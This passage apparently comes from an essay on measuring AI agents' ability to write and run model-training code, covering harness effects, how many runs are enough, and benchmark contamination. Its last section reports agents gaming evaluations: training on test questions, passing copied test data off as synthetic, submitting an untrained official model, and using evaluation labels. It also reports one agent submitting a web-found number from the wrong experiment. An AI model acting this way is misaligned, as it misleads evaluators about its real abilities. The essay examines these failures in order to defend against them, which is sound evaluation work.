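Here $C(s)$ is the processor time needed to reach the score $s$, which is the final score of the model or the expert, whichever did worse. If the model needs 20 hours to reach the score that the expert reached in 40, the multiplier $m$ is 2. The best model, Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. This figure covers seven of the eight tasks because the model refused the other one.

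The older model o1 had a multiplier of only 0.07 with the same capable Coder. It often kept tuning the hyperparameters of its first working solution. Good programming therefore can't make up for a poor choice of experiments, and if o1 had failed an end-to-end test, the result would not have shown whether the programming or the choice of experiments was at fault.

A high multiplier isn't evidence that the model can write training code, because Opus 4.8 wrote all of it. The same design could measure that ability if an evaluator instead kept the experiment descriptions fixed, gave them to different Coders, and checked how often each one produced a correct program. This would be similar to the version of the paired test with a written description but no code.

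The split might handicap a model because the Researcher never sees the code, so Jaffe and Sherburn also let Opus 4.8 do both jobs. Its multiplier was 0.80 on its own and 0.84 with the split, a difference well within the uncertainty. Working alone, it made about three times as many training runs and cost about half as much. Opus 4.8 was the programmer in both cases, so the result doesn't show that programming ability is unimportant. Another model might lose more from the separation.

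TasteVal also makes the work easier by giving every attempt a clear score. On four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method, so the Researcher had to build its own test. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant, but Opus 4.5's tests often predicted the final score poorly. A paired test of training code should therefore use the same evaluation script in every version, so that an agent's failure to measure its model isn't mistaken for a failure to train it.

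### The harness can decide the result

GPT-5.1 Codex Max averaged 19.7 on PostTrainBench in Codex, its developer's own harness, but scored 7.7 in OpenCode, about the same as the untrained models (7.5). The models it trained in OpenCode solved fewer programming problems than the untrained ones (5.8% compared with 12.8%). Someone who saw only the OpenCode results might conclude that GPT-5.1 Codex Max can't build a training pipeline at all. Rank and colleagues ran the OpenCode version only once and the Codex version three times, but the 12-point gap is much larger than the standard deviation between the Codex runs (2.5). Claude Opus 4.5, however, scored about the same in OpenCode (17.3) as in Claude Code (17.1).

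The harness matters just as much when the agent only has to run code. On the original CORE-Bench, Opus 4.5 scored 42% in the benchmark's own harness, CORE-Agent, and 78% in Claude Code before the grading corrections. But Claude Opus 4.1 did worse in Claude Code, where the public leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, lists it at 42%, than in CORE-Agent, where it reached 51%. On the corrected version, GPT-5.4 solved 37 of 39 tasks in Codex but only 20 in CORE-Agent, where Opus 4.6 solved all 39.

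For example, in one task the agent had to rerun a PyTorch program that trains a classifier. In Codex, GPT-5.4 ran the program, which crashed because a file path was too long for the extra processes that load the data. The agent found the cause, switched those processes off and got the right answer. In CORE-Agent, the links to the data pointed to a folder that didn't exist. GPT-5.4 left them broken, searched the web for the paper's results and submitted a number from the wrong experiment. Opus 4.6, also in CORE-Agent, found the same kind of broken link, recreated it and solved the task.

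TML-bench uses one harness for every model, which makes the comparison simpler but can favour models that suit that harness. If each model runs in its developer's harness, a difference in scores may come from the software around the model. To measure what a model can do, it seems best to try at least two harnesses and treat the higher score as a lower bound on its ability. A comparison between working with and without a script should use the same harness for both.

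### How many runs are enough?

Agents can get very different results from identical instructions. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran six combinations of harness and model 52 times each on the flight-delay task. They scored each delivered model by the probability that it ranks a late flight above an on-time one. Among runs that followed the rules, the scores within one combination typically had a standard deviation of 0.0107, while the average scores of the best and worst combinations differed by only 0.0095. When they compared two combinations that used the same model, with three runs of each, the weaker one scored higher 28–44% of the time.

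For a standard test with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of runs needed for each agent is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{16\,s^2}{d^2}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation between runs and $d$ is the difference. The largest gap between two harnesses with the same model was 0.0053, which would take about 66 runs of each to detect.

It was much easier to show that agents could improve the script. In the comparison of two models from the same family, the average gain over the starting code was 0.0277, or 2.7 standard deviations. In the main study, every run that followed the rules beat the starting code. A few runs can therefore be enough to show that an agent has an ability, even if they can't show which of two agents has more of it.

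For a task that an agent either passes or fails, $s^2$ is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the success rate. By the same formula, detecting a difference between 80% and 50% takes about 36 attempts in each version, and detecting one between 50% and 40% takes about 390. Measuring the repair rate takes even more attempts, because only failed first programs count towards it. With 100 tasks and 70 failed first programs, agent A's repair rate of 29% has a standard error of about 5 points. With 20 tasks and 14 failed first programs, the standard error is about 12 points, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 5% to 50%.

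An evaluation should include failed runs in its results. TML-bench reports the median score of five successful runs, so an agent that crashes half the time can have the same median as one that never crashes. TML-bench therefore also reports the success rate.

### Good scores without good training

An agent can also get a high score by breaking the rules. When Rank and colleagues later tested additional agents on PostTrainBench, an AI judge flagged five of them for a total of 23 cases of contamination, meaning that test material had got into the training data. Some agents loaded the test questions directly, and others copied them into data they described as synthetic. In a separate case, Kimi K2.5 failed several times to fine-tune Qwen3-1.7B and then submitted the official version instead.

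Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score and the most flags, with 12 in 84 runs. Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat, which may be true, though Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score and no flags. The judge can also miss cheating or flag runs that didn't cheat, and it is given only the code from each run.

Giving flagged runs the untrained model's score removes the reward for cheating but makes the average harder to interpret. Opus 4.6 attempted HumanEval 12 times and received eight flags. If each flag belongs to a different run, its published average of 24.7% combines eight untrained models' scores with four real ones that averaged perhaps 40–50%. The average is therefore a poor estimate of how well Opus 4.6 can train a model to program. Reporting rule violations separately from successes and failures would be clearer.

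A few rule violations can also determine who appears best. In the flight-delay study, only ten of 312 runs broke the data rules, but they included the seven highest-scoring runs. Five trained on labelled data meant only for evaluation, and the other five calculated features from the whole batch of flights they were supposed to predict one by one. Removing these ten runs lowered the best score from 0.829 to 0.770 but hardly changed the averages. Someone who ran an agent many times and kept the top score would probably have picked a run that broke the rules.

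A clean rerun would not catch most of these cases, because the forbidden data can be part of the submitted program. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka checked how every program used the labels. They recommend keeping the evaluation labels behind a scoring tool, so that the agent can get a score but can't train on the labels. In TasteVal, the Researcher never sees the test set, and an AI auditor reviews every run. The auditor flagged none of the final submissions from four of the strongest models. Zhou and colleagues tested Singularity-Bench for weaknesses that agents could exploit, and strengthened its evaluation software.

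Even an honest gain may be specific to the data the agent used for tuning. The agents in the flight-delay study trained their models on flights from 2005 and checked them on flights from 2006. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka tested the same programs on 2007 flights, only a third of the improvement over the original script remained.
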